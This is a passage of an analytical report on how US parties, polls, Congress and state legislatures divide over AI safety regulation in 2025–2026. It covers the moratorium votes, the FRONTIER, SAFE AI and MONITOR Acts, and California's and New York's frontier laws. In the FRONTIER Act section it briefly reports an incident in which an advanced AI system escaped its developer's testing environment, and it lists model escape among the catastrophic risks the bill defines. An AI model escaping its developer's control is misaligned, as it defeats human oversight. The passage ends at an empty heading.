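The reversal in Pew's first two rows coincided with a change in the party in power and is hard to explain by anything about AI. That series therefore mainly measures trust in whichever administration is in office.

The gap between the parties is larger when a question names the president. *Trump and AI* (2026) reports results from an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16. Safety was the top priority in AI for 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans, a gap of 7 points. In the same poll, 4% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans approved of Trump's handling of AI policy, a gap of 36 points. The document names no sponsor, so it calls for as much caution as an advocacy group's poll. Its sample doesn't look unusual, though, since Trump's overall approval was 37%, close to the 34% that Quinnipiac found later that month.

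Among the same Republicans, 77% approved of Trump's performance as president, but on AI policy 42% weren't sure what they thought of him and only 18% disapproved. Those who didn't approve of his AI policy were mostly unsure about it rather than opposed.

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent in 2024, would have done better than Trump on AI regulation. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight issues tested, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. More tellingly, 22% of each party thought the two would have done about the same on AI, compared with about 7% on immigration. Most people still based their answer on the candidates' names.

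Advocacy groups can make use of this effect. In December 2025 the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, asked 1,800 registered voters how much they trusted "the Trump Administration" to regulate AI in a way that protects the public. In the group's *National Tracking Poll #2512120* (2026), 39% answered "not at all" and 16% "not a lot". Two months later, Pew asked about the US government instead and found more distrust overall, so naming Trump didn't obviously inflate the total. But many of the group's respondents were probably giving their opinion of Trump, and their answers are weak evidence of what voters want done about AI.

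Views of AI companies are harder to interpret. The Axios Harris Poll 100 scores the reputations of the country's most visible companies. Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* (2026) reports that OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok, but it was only 1 point for Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Anthropic ranked 15th overall and OpenAI 68th.

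Partisans seem to have judged the companies partly as friends or opponents of the president. If Democrats had simply come to dislike AI, their opinion of Anthropic should have fallen too. But Anthropic's relations with the White House differ from those of the other companies. Earlier in 2026 it angered the administration by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons.

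Closeness to Trump doesn't fully explain the ratings. If it did, Democrats would have rated Anthropic much higher than Republicans did. Perhaps Republicans warmed to AI companies in general but cooled toward Anthropic, and the two effects canceled out. Or perhaps most people never heard about the quarrel and liked the company's products. One company is too little evidence to choose between these explanations.

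Part of the divide is probably about AI itself. In the Axios Harris poll, 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their career opportunities and wages. Among employed people in Annenberg's first survey, 50% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans worried about losing their job or some of their hours because of AI. Younger people lean Democratic and have more of their careers ahead of them, which may explain some of the gap. Americans also tend to be gloomier about the economy when the other party holds the presidency, so even these personal fears may partly reflect views of Trump.

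Some gaps look like older party disputes, such as the one over the environment, carried over to AI. In Annenberg's summer survey, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI's overall effect on the country to be negative. For its effect on the environment, the figures were 58% and 37%.

News coverage has sometimes exaggerated the change. In the Axios Harris poll, 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year, compared with 44% of Republicans, but The Washington Times (2026) wrote of the results that Democrats had almost no favorable view of AI companies.

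On balance, the trust gaps have more to do with who holds the White House than with AI. They could shrink or reverse under a Democratic president, as the gap in Pew's government series already did once in the other direction. They still matter now because trust in the current government affects which bills people support.

### Which party voters trust more on AI

Voters were also undecided about which party would handle AI better, and polls in September 2026 gave conflicting results. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a New York Times/Siena poll put Republicans ahead 42% to 40%. That is a statistical tie, but AI was the only issue in the poll on which Republicans led. A week later, Rasmussen Reports found that Democrats had "a significant advantage".

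Two other polls help explain the difference. Fox News (2026) surveyed 1,001 registered voters in April, and the Quinnipiac University Poll surveyed registered voters in late September (*Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House*, 2026).

| Better party on AI | Democrats | Republicans | Neither or no answer | Democratic lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, April 17–20 | 51% | 46% | 3% | 5 points |
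| New York Times/Siena, released September 15 | 40% | 42% | 18% | −2 points |
| Quinnipiac, released September 29 | 42% | 29% | 29% | 13 points |

The New York Times/Siena and Quinnipiac results differ by 15 points. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, chance alone would rarely make them differ by more than about 8 to 10 points.

Question wording may explain some of the contrast between the two polls. Almost everyone in the Fox News poll picked a party, and people who have no opinion about AI but have to pick will usually name the party they already like. In the Quinnipiac poll, 13% volunteered that there was no difference and 16% gave no opinion, for a total of 29%. But these uncommitted voters can't easily explain the whole contrast, because 21 of those 29 points would have to go to Republicans to produce a tie.

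Differences in the samples don't explain it well either. If the New York Times/Siena sample had simply contained more Republicans, Democrats should have done worse in it on every issue. Instead, they led by 7 points on the economy, compared with 6 in Quinnipiac's poll, and by 7 on immigration, compared with 3. Rasmussen Reports polled only likely voters, which could have helped either party. In the New York Times/Siena poll, Republicans trailed on AI by 32 points among voters under 30 and led by 15 among those aged 45 to 64. Young people vote less, so a likely-voter sample should have helped Republicans on AI. But such samples also favor the party whose supporters are keener to vote, which in September 2026 was probably the Democrats.

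The remaining possible explanation is timing. The New York Times and Siena had finished interviewing by September 15, when the president had only just begun publicly attacking AI risk warnings. Rasmussen Reports interviewed people on September 16, 17 and 20, and Quinnipiac released its results nine days later. Voters who wanted more caution may have moved away from the Republicans in between. This is the most plausible explanation, but it rests on different pollsters asking different questions. One pollster asking the same question before and after would have been much better evidence.

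Even a real Democratic lead on AI wouldn't show that Democrats own the issue. Their lead in the Quinnipiac and Rasmussen Reports polls may mostly reflect a general preference for Democrats in a bad year for Republicans. In Quinnipiac's poll, Democrats led by 13 points on AI and by 12 points when voters said which party they wanted to control the House. Rasmussen Reports' *Democrats Maintain Advantage on Taxes* had Democrats ahead that week on taxes too, an issue Republicans have long owned.

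Of the seven issues Quinnipiac asked about, AI had the largest share of voters who named neither party. The share was 22% on corruption, the next highest, and 9% on immigration. But 71% of voters said they preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) summarizes an October Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters thought neither the administration nor Congress took the risks seriously enough. If Egan is right that parties earn ownership of an issue through years of spending and lawmaking, neither party had yet done enough to own AI.

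## What do votes and bills in Congress show?

Congress has not yet passed or rejected a major bill on frontier AI, so there is no party breakdown of a vote on catastrophic risk. The closest substitute is the Senate's 99–1 vote in 2025 to protect state AI laws, but it makes the parties look more united than they were. Sponsor lists are weaker evidence than votes, but they do exist for frontier AI bills. In the summer of 2026, the best-known of these bills had equal numbers of Republican and Democratic sponsors. By December, only one of the three leading bills had a Republican sponsor.

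### The moratorium in the House

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a package of more than a thousand pages that contained much of President Trump's program on taxes, spending and immigration. The House passed the package by 215 votes to 214. All the votes in favor came from Republicans. Two Republicans and all 212 Democrats who voted were against, and one Republican voted "present" (House Republican Cloakroom, 2025).

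Members had no separate vote on the moratorium, so the almost complete party split on the package doesn't show that the parties were divided on AI. The three Republicans who withheld their support had other reasons. Bloomberg Government's *Vulnerable House Members Arm Midterm Rivals With Trump Bill Votes* (2025) describes them all as hardliners on government spending. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the package, said in June that she hadn't known the AI provision was in it. Andrews's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* reports that she was then among the members who refused to support the final bill if the provision stayed.

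A second House vote confirms that the moratorium mattered little to the first. In July the House voted on the Senate's version of the package, which no longer contained the moratorium. Removing it won over no Democrats, and the result was 218 to 214, according to House Republican Cloakroom's *Vote Series III* (2025).

### Broadband money and a failed compromise

The Senate had to redesign the moratorium because its budget reconciliation rules exclude provisions with almost no effect on the budget, such as a plain ban on enforcing state laws. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, tied the moratorium to federal grants for high-speed internet. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* explains that under his version, states that regulated AI models could lose their share of $500 million in new grants. The Senate parliamentarian,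 who advises on the rules, accepted this after the committee specified that the condition wouldn't apply to the program's existing $42 billion.

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, said the revised wording still put the $42 billion at risk. Linking the plan to the budget had solved a procedural problem, but it also stirred political opposition. Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans objected because their states already had AI laws they valued and because the plan endangered popular internet grants.

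Supporters of the moratorium argued that without it, one large state could make policy for the whole country. A company trains a model once and then offers it in every state, so it might follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. Reason counted nearly 100 state AI laws in force and nearly 1,000 more pending. Cruz warned of states "strangling AI deployment with EU-style regulation", and other supporters argued that American companies needed freedom from such rules to compete with China. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, thought a pause would help Congress build a national framework. The White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios backed the moratorium, and Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) calls it the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta.

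Opponents replied that Congress had no national rules to replace the state ones. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, told the Senate that it "has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology", and listed bills on online privacy and on fake images and voices that it had failed to pass. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, saw the moratorium as federal overreach that would stop states from experimenting.

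The disagreement is largely about what Congress would have done next. A moratorium on state AI laws would have done little harm if Congress had passed good national rules within a year or two, but if it had passed nothing, the country would have gone ten years with hardly any rules written for AI. Opponents had another reason to expect Congress to pass nothing. Companies that face many different state laws have an incentive to ask Congress for a single national one, and a moratorium would have given them relief without it.

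Over the last weekend of June, Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a compromise. It cut the moratorium to five years and exempted general laws on matters such as children's online safety and the use of a person's name, image or voice. The exemptions mattered to Blackburn, whose state has a large music industry and a 2024 law against AI imitations of performers' voices. But an exempted law still couldn't place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, warned that this phrase would cause lawsuits and might leave the laws Blackburn cared about unprotected. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group that favors light regulation, thought the new text made those laws safer.

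Blackburn withdrew from the deal less than a day after making it. She said in a statement that the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). She wanted Congress to pass federal laws on children's safety and privacy before it blocked state ones. She then joined Cantwell in offering an amendment to remove the moratorium. According to Inside Privacy, their cosponsors were Democrat Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Republican Susan Collins of Maine.

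### One provision, two very different votes

The Senate adopted the amendment at 4:24 a.m. on July 1, 2025, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting against it. The Senate Press Gallery's log, *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025), also records that an amendment on wind and solar power failed 47 to 53 on a party-line vote thirteen minutes later.

| Vote in 2025 | Democrats and allies | Republicans | Party gap |
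|---|---|---|---|
| House, May: against the package that contained the moratorium | 212 of 212 (100%) | 2 of 217 (1%) | +99 points |
| Senate, July 1, 4:24 a.m.: to remove the moratorium | 47 of 47 (100%) | 52 of 53 (98%) | +2 points |
| Senate, July 1, 4:37 a.m.: for the wind and solar amendment | 47 of 47 (100%) | 0 of 53 (0%) | +100 points |

(The House row leaves out the Republican who voted "present".)

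The first two rows both concern the moratorium, yet the party gap differs by 97 points. Most of that difference arose because House Republicans could reject the moratorium only by defeating their president's main bill, while senators could remove it and still pass the rest. The third row shows that the Senate was not especially cooperative that night. A separate vote didn't guarantee agreement, since senators also voted separately on wind and solar power and split completely along party lines.

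Conversely, if Congress ever attaches AI safety rules to a bill that one party can't accept for other reasons, the vote will look like a party fight over AI, regardless of what members think of the rules.

### Why 99–1 overstates the agreement

The 99 senators who voted to remove the moratorium included at least one committed supporter of it, Cruz himself. He was still defending the compromise on the Senate floor that night, and said Trump had called it "a terrific agreement". He then withdrew it and, PBS reported, blamed its failure on opponents including China, California's governor and a teachers' union leader. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* quotes his admission that "many of my colleagues would prefer not to vote on this matter".

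Their reluctance is understandable. Andrews counts Blackburn among four Republican senators who had vocally opposed the provision from the start. If these four and all 47 Democrats and allies voted to remove it, the amendment would pass with at least 51 votes, whatever the other 49 Republicans did. A senator who voted against the amendment would have gained nothing and could have faced advertisements about siding with technology companies against children. Tillis had less to fear from them because he had announced two days earlier that he wouldn't run for reelection.

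The same count gives a rough range for the real party gap. If only the four vocal Republicans (8% of Republican senators) truly objected to the moratorium, the gap was about 92 points. If all 52 objected, it was 2 points. The true gap lies between these figures, probably well away from both. Many Republicans seem to have had no strong opinion about the moratorium, and a majority of Republican governors had asked Congress to drop it, which gave Republican senators a respectable reason to do so.

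We can also infer little from the vote about senators' views on catastrophic risk. Blackburn's argument was about children, artists and the censorship of conservatives. Cantwell spoke of robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars after the vote, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states* reports that AI safety advocates opposed the moratorium, alongside state lawmakers and a group of bereaved parents. But no state had enacted a law aimed at catastrophic AI risk, so senators weren't choosing whether to keep one. California and New York enacted such laws later that year, and the moratorium would have made them pointless.

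The vote is good evidence for a narrower claim, that Republican senators didn't want to be seen taking away their own states' power to protect children from AI. Their reluctance was enough to defeat a proposal that the president's advisers and the largest technology companies wanted.

### Preemption after the moratorium

Supporters of preemption tried again in late 2025, when Republican leaders in the House looked for a way to add it to the annual defense bill, which members of both parties are reluctant to oppose. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that this attempt also failed. Unlike the budget package, the defense bill was open to a filibuster, so Senate Democrats could have blocked it.

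Trump then acted without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the order also called for a legislative proposal to preempt state AI laws. The proposal was to leave child safety laws alone, which addressed one of Blackburn's objections. The order made preemption more clearly Trump's own cause, which probably made it harder for a Democrat to support.

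A few Democrats supported a version of it anyway. In June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, with two more sponsors from each party. The draft gave part of what they wanted to both Obernolte, who had backed the 2025 moratorium, and Trahan, who wanted stronger oversight of AI.

| | 2025 moratorium | June 2026 draft |
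|---|---|---|
| Length of preemption | Ten years | Three years |
| State laws affected | Most laws written specifically for AI | Laws specifically about how companies develop AI models |
| New federal safety rules | None | Published safety plans, outside audits and fines of up to $1 million a day |

The distinction between developing and using AI was central to the deal. For example, a state could still have regulated a company's use of AI to screen job applicants, but not how a developer trained the model. But state frontier AI laws are mostly about development, and Roll Call reports that a document from Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. State attorneys general could have enforced the new federal standards, but the states couldn't have made stricter ones.

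The reaction was harsh, especially from people who might have been Trahan's allies. Labor unions, consumer advocates and a House Democratic commission on AI rejected the draft within hours. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that supports AI regulation, had already started an advertising campaign in her state against a ban on state AI laws. Its president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, complained that the draft would turn a floor, which states can add to, into a ceiling, which they can't exceed.

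Other critics liked much of the draft. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its bipartisanship and its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but didn't think it offered enough to justify preemption. LawAI called it a true bipartisan compromise, "which means that everyone hates it". It recommended against passing the draft as written, but said a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. These critics objected to how much state power the draft would give up in return for its federal rules, not to a Democrat and a Republican working together.

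### The FRONTIER Act and other joint bills

Seven weeks later, the same six sponsors introduced a revised version of the draft's safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act. They further narrowed the preemption, which in the June draft would have covered any state law specifically about developing AI models. The new bill would set a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and the reporting of catastrophic risk, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

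This bill is much better evidence than the moratorium about what lawmakers think of catastrophic risk, because that is its subject. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines the risk as a foreseeable and material chance that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

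- help with making a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that isn't publicly available elsewhere
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- a model's escape from the control of its developer or user

The requirements grow with the size of the company. A developer counts as "large" if, over three years, it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. A large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it follows the plan. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, must also have a government-licensed organization assess whether its safety measures are adequate.

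"Adequate" here means that a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. People who mainly fear a disaster can support this test because it makes companies justify the risks they take, as can people who mainly fear overregulation, because it allows some risk. How strict the test would be in practice depends on who weighs the benefits and risks, and the bill leaves much of that to the licensed organizations and a new official in the Commerce Department.

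In their statements, the sponsors differed more in emphasis than in their view of the danger. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, stressed that the bill would spare startups from "unnecessary federal red tape". Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire". But Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, also argued for the bill by citing a recent incident in which an advanced AI system broke out of its developer's testing environment. Obernolte and Trahan both promised protection from catastrophic risk and presented a single national standard as an advantage.

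Democrats and Republicans also introduced other AI bills together on July 23, the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) announced a bill by Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off. The Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) describes a Senate bill by Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, that would let companies share information about AI security threats. A member of each party also led the House version.

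The longest-running Senate partnership on frontier AI is between Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. In September 2025 they introduced a bill that would create a federal program to evaluate and monitor advanced AI systems. Hawley had opposed the state-law moratorium, so he can't be pursuing federal safety rules as a way to get rid of state ones. In September 2026 the two senators asked congressional leaders for a vote, arguing in a letter that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

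### Eleven bills without a floor vote

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. Clearing a committee is a real achievement, because committees do most of the detailed work on legislation. But the majority party's leaders decide which bills the full House votes on, and they seldom choose ones that would divide their own members.

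Ten House members had written to the leaders of both parties the day before, asking them to take up AI legislation immediately. Their letter, published in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), described recent AI cyberattacks as "warning shots" before true catastrophes. Seven signers were Democrats, and the three Republicans were Obernolte, Franklin and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania.

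Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, had already signaled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that lasted until after the election. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes him as saying that Congress should "not smother American innovation" with burdensome rules. Trahan shared that concern but disagreed that these bills would smother innovation. In June, she had said her draft would meet the challenge "without smothering American innovation".

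Lack of time can't fully explain the missing votes. On September 16, the day of the letter, the House passed a bill that, according to the Associated Press, would require state regulators to consider making data centers pay the full cost of the new power they need. Electricity prices were a safer subject for Republican leaders because the president had just dismissed warnings about AI risk but wasn't defending higher prices.

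Because of the delay, the public evidence of House members' positions on the FRONTIER Act consists mainly of its six sponsors, just over 1% of the House. A floor vote would have put about 430 members on record.

### Three bills in December

The election gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. On November 19, two Democrats and a Republican published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, and had a discussion draft ready by early December. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to the Targeted News Service. By then Trahan had released a new version of the FRONTIER Act, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor.

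*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

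Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act to be the strongest bill. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government safety standards. Officials could also limit how quickly a developer's models gained new capabilities. They could require human oversight of AI development, which would in effect let them ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

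| Proposal | Republican sponsors | Democratic sponsors | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | 3 | 3 | Overrides laws on developing AI models for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | 3 | 3 | Sets a uniform standard for transparency, audits and reporting |
| SAFE AI Act, November–December 2026 | 1 | 2 | Allows stronger state laws |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, by December 2026 | 0 | At least 1 | Allows stronger state laws |
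| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | 0 | 1 or more | Allows stronger state laws |

Two things changed between the second row and the third. The bills stopped overriding stronger state laws, and most of the Republican sponsors disappeared.

### Sorting, or a quarrel over preemption?

One explanation is that the parties have begun to divide over AI safety itself. In that case, Republicans should be withdrawing support from frontier AI bills regardless of what the bills do about state laws. Another is that the parties disagree about preemption, meaning whether federal law should override state AI laws. If so, the Republicans who withdraw support should be the ones who wanted a national standard, and those who care about states' powers should have no reason to do so.

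The individual cases fit the second explanation better. Obernolte supported the moratorium in 2025 and has sought a national standard ever since, and he isn't a sponsor of the version of his bill that lacks one. Trahan has said she is still in talks with him, which suggests he hasn't lost interest in safety rules. Celeste Maloy of Utah, the only Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, has different priorities. She praised the bill because it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Her Democratic cosponsor Sara Jacobs made the same point when she called the bill a floor, not a ceiling.

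Maloy sponsored the strictest of the three bills, which also suggests that some Republicans will accept more than weak rules. A bill with only Democratic sponsors can still be close to Republican practice. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalize what the Trump administration was already doing. In the same week, a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

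But the FRONTIER Act's drop from three Republican sponsors to none reflects the decisions of only three people, too few to be conclusive. Other things besides preemption also changed between July and December. The president had campaigned against warnings about AI risk, and Republicans had lost an election. Any of the three might have dropped the bill to avoid a conflict with the White House. The newest bills had also had only days or weeks to attract supporters.

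Equal numbers of Democratic and Republican sponsors on the July bill don't prove that the parties supported it equally. Lawmakers who want a bill to look bipartisan often recruit sponsors in pairs, one from each party, and the same six people appear on both the June draft and the July bill. The September letter, with seven Democrats and three Republicans, may be closer to the balance among members who were eager to act. It suggests that Democrats were already more eager than Republicans before the December bills appeared.

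Preemption could also start partisan sorting on AI safety, even though it is a dispute over which government should make the rules. Suppose nearly all Democrats come to reject any limit on state laws, while nearly all Republicans refuse to vote for a safety bill without one. Members of both parties could then sincerely favor audits and incident reports and still oppose each other on every bill that contained them. Voters would see Democrats voting for AI safety bills and Republicans voting against them, and might conclude that only Democrats want safety rules.

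That hasn't happened yet, because preemption still divides Republicans. Cruz and Obernolte have supported it, while Blackburn, Hawley and Paul opposed the broad version in 2025. Some Democrats have moved toward it too. Trahan, Subramanyam and Scott Peters of California accepted a limited form in July, when it helped them win Republican partners. Democrats are about to take control of Congress, so they have less reason to make that trade in the House, where a simple majority is enough. But they will still need Republican votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and Trump would have to sign the result.

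All of these bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The clearest test would be a new bill with the same safety requirements and narrow preemption as the July bill. If Obernolte, Franklin and Houchin sponsored it, the dispute over state laws would explain most of their absence in December. If they refused, after sponsoring the same provisions six months earlier, partisan sorting would be the better explanation.

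## Do Republican and Democratic states treat AI differently?

Republican and Democratic states differ on frontier AI, but their laws on many other AI issues have become more alike. By July 2026 only California, New York and Illinois had passed laws that make developers plan for catastrophic AI risk, and Democrats control all three. Both Republican and Democratic states have passed laws on chatbots, sexual deepfakes and health insurers' use of AI.

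### California's SB 53

California's first attempt failed in 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047, a bill by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required frontier AI developers to undergo outside audits, build in a way to shut their models down and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Newsom agreed that the problem was urgent but wanted rules based on empirical evidence. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that the bill had also unnerved prominent California politicians, including Nancy Pelosi, who didn't want to antagonize the technology industry.

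Newsom then convened a group of experts, and Wiener drew on their June 2025 report for a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) explains its main requirements. They apply in full to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn over $500 million a year. These companies must:

- publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it
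- publish a safety report before releasing each new frontier model
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent

The law also protects employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks, which it defines as events that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But it sets no standard for how safe a model has to be, and the state can't use it to block a release. Late amendments in September cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025).

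Republican support for the bill seems to have fallen sharply as it was amended. In May 2025 the state Senate passed an early version by 37 votes to 0, with all ten Republicans in favor. That version mainly protected whistleblowers and included plans for a public computing center for researchers. The Assembly later added the safety plans, reports and fines. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) gives the final votes as 59 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate, without a breakdown by party. If the eight senators who voted no were all Republicans, which is likely in a chamber with 30 Democrats, at most two of the ten Republican senators still supported the bill.

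In the Assembly, 7 members voted no and 14 didn't vote. A California bill needs a majority of all members to pass, so not voting has the same effect as voting no, and it attracts less attention.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Like SB 53, it required frontier developers to publish safety plans and follow them, but it gave them only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It would also have banned them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a billion dollars in damage (MultiState, *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*, 2025).

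| Vote in 2025 | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Senate, May: early version of SB 53 | 27 of 27 (100%) | 10 of 10 (100%) | 0 points |
| New York Assembly, June: RAISE Act | 95 of 95 (100%) | 24 of 46 (52%) | +48 points |
| New York Senate, June: RAISE Act | 37 of 38 (97%) | 21 of 21 (100%) | −3 points |

(The percentages leave out members who didn't vote.)

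Republicans in the New York Senate backed the bill unanimously, while those in the Assembly split almost evenly on the same day, which suggests that the party had no settled position. But Democrats had large enough majorities in both chambers to pass the bill alone, so Republican support didn't decide the outcome. The votes also came six months before President Trump ordered his administration to challenge state AI laws.

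Again, a Democratic governor weakened the bill. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied against it, and Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after legislative leaders agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The changes removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The Senate passed the amended version in January 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was passed by Senate* (2026) lists duties much like those in SB 53 and the same $500 million revenue threshold. The 45 Republicans who voted yes in June had supported a stricter law than the one New York adopted.

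Illinois followed in 2026 with a similar law, SB 315, which also requires outside audits from 2028. Engine, a group that represents startups, objects in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that standards designed for the largest models also affect small companies that build products on them. Supporters of SB 53 had answered the same complaint by pointing out that the law places no duties on small developers and requires large ones to do little more than they already do voluntarily.

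Other Democratic states have taken smaller steps. Connecticut protected whistleblowers at frontier developers and can now select up to five organizations to test AI systems against state standards in a pilot program. Virginia is studying whether to use such organizations, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026).

### Republican bills in Utah and Florida

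The closest Republican equivalent was a bill from Doug Fiefia, a state representative in Utah. It would have required AI companies to publish safety and child-protection plans, a central requirement similar to SB 53's. The White House opposed the bill, and the legislature ended its session on March 6, 2026, without passing it.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the administration generally believes safeguards, including those for children, should ultimately come from Washington. Fiefia also wanted a federal standard, but said that "silencing states is not the answer" while his constituents needed protection. White House pressure must have made the bill harder for other Republicans to support, but it may not have been decisive, since many bills die at the end of a session.

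In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican, promoted an AI "bill of rights" that included limits on AI systems' use of people's names and images without their consent. A state House bill with similar aims would have required a parent's permission before a child could use certain chatbots. The proposals stalled in the House, where the main obstacle was Speaker Danny Perez, also a Republican, who said he would rather let federal regulators take the lead.

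Florida's proposals failed even though they covered the kinds of harm that other Republican states were regulating at the time and had little to do with catastrophic risk. So the reluctance of Republican leaders in these two states can't come only from skepticism about human extinction.

Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Bloomberg Government that Republican legislators believe in these bills, but governors and speakers "get cowed and intimidated". Carson campaigns for AI regulation, and Perez may sincerely prefer a single national rule. But whether the reason is intimidation or sincere preference, the president's position would be an important signal to state leaders in his party. Newsom and Hochul also faced pressure from companies, but they had less to fear from defying Trump because most of their voters disliked him.

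Texas, a Republican state, passed an AI law in 2025 that requires state agencies to tell people when they are dealing with AI on government websites, bans collecting biometric identifiers without consent, and restricts using AI to make sexual material involving children. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Giovanni Capriglione, thought states should regulate things "we absolutely do not want artificial intelligence to do" rather than what it could do in theory.

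This disagreement is about method, and people on either side can care equally about public safety. Under a frontier safety law, companies must look for dangers that may never materialize, which Capriglione's side sees as regulation based on speculation. Supporters of such laws reply that waiting for proof of a catastrophic harm could mean acting too late.

### Defending state powers

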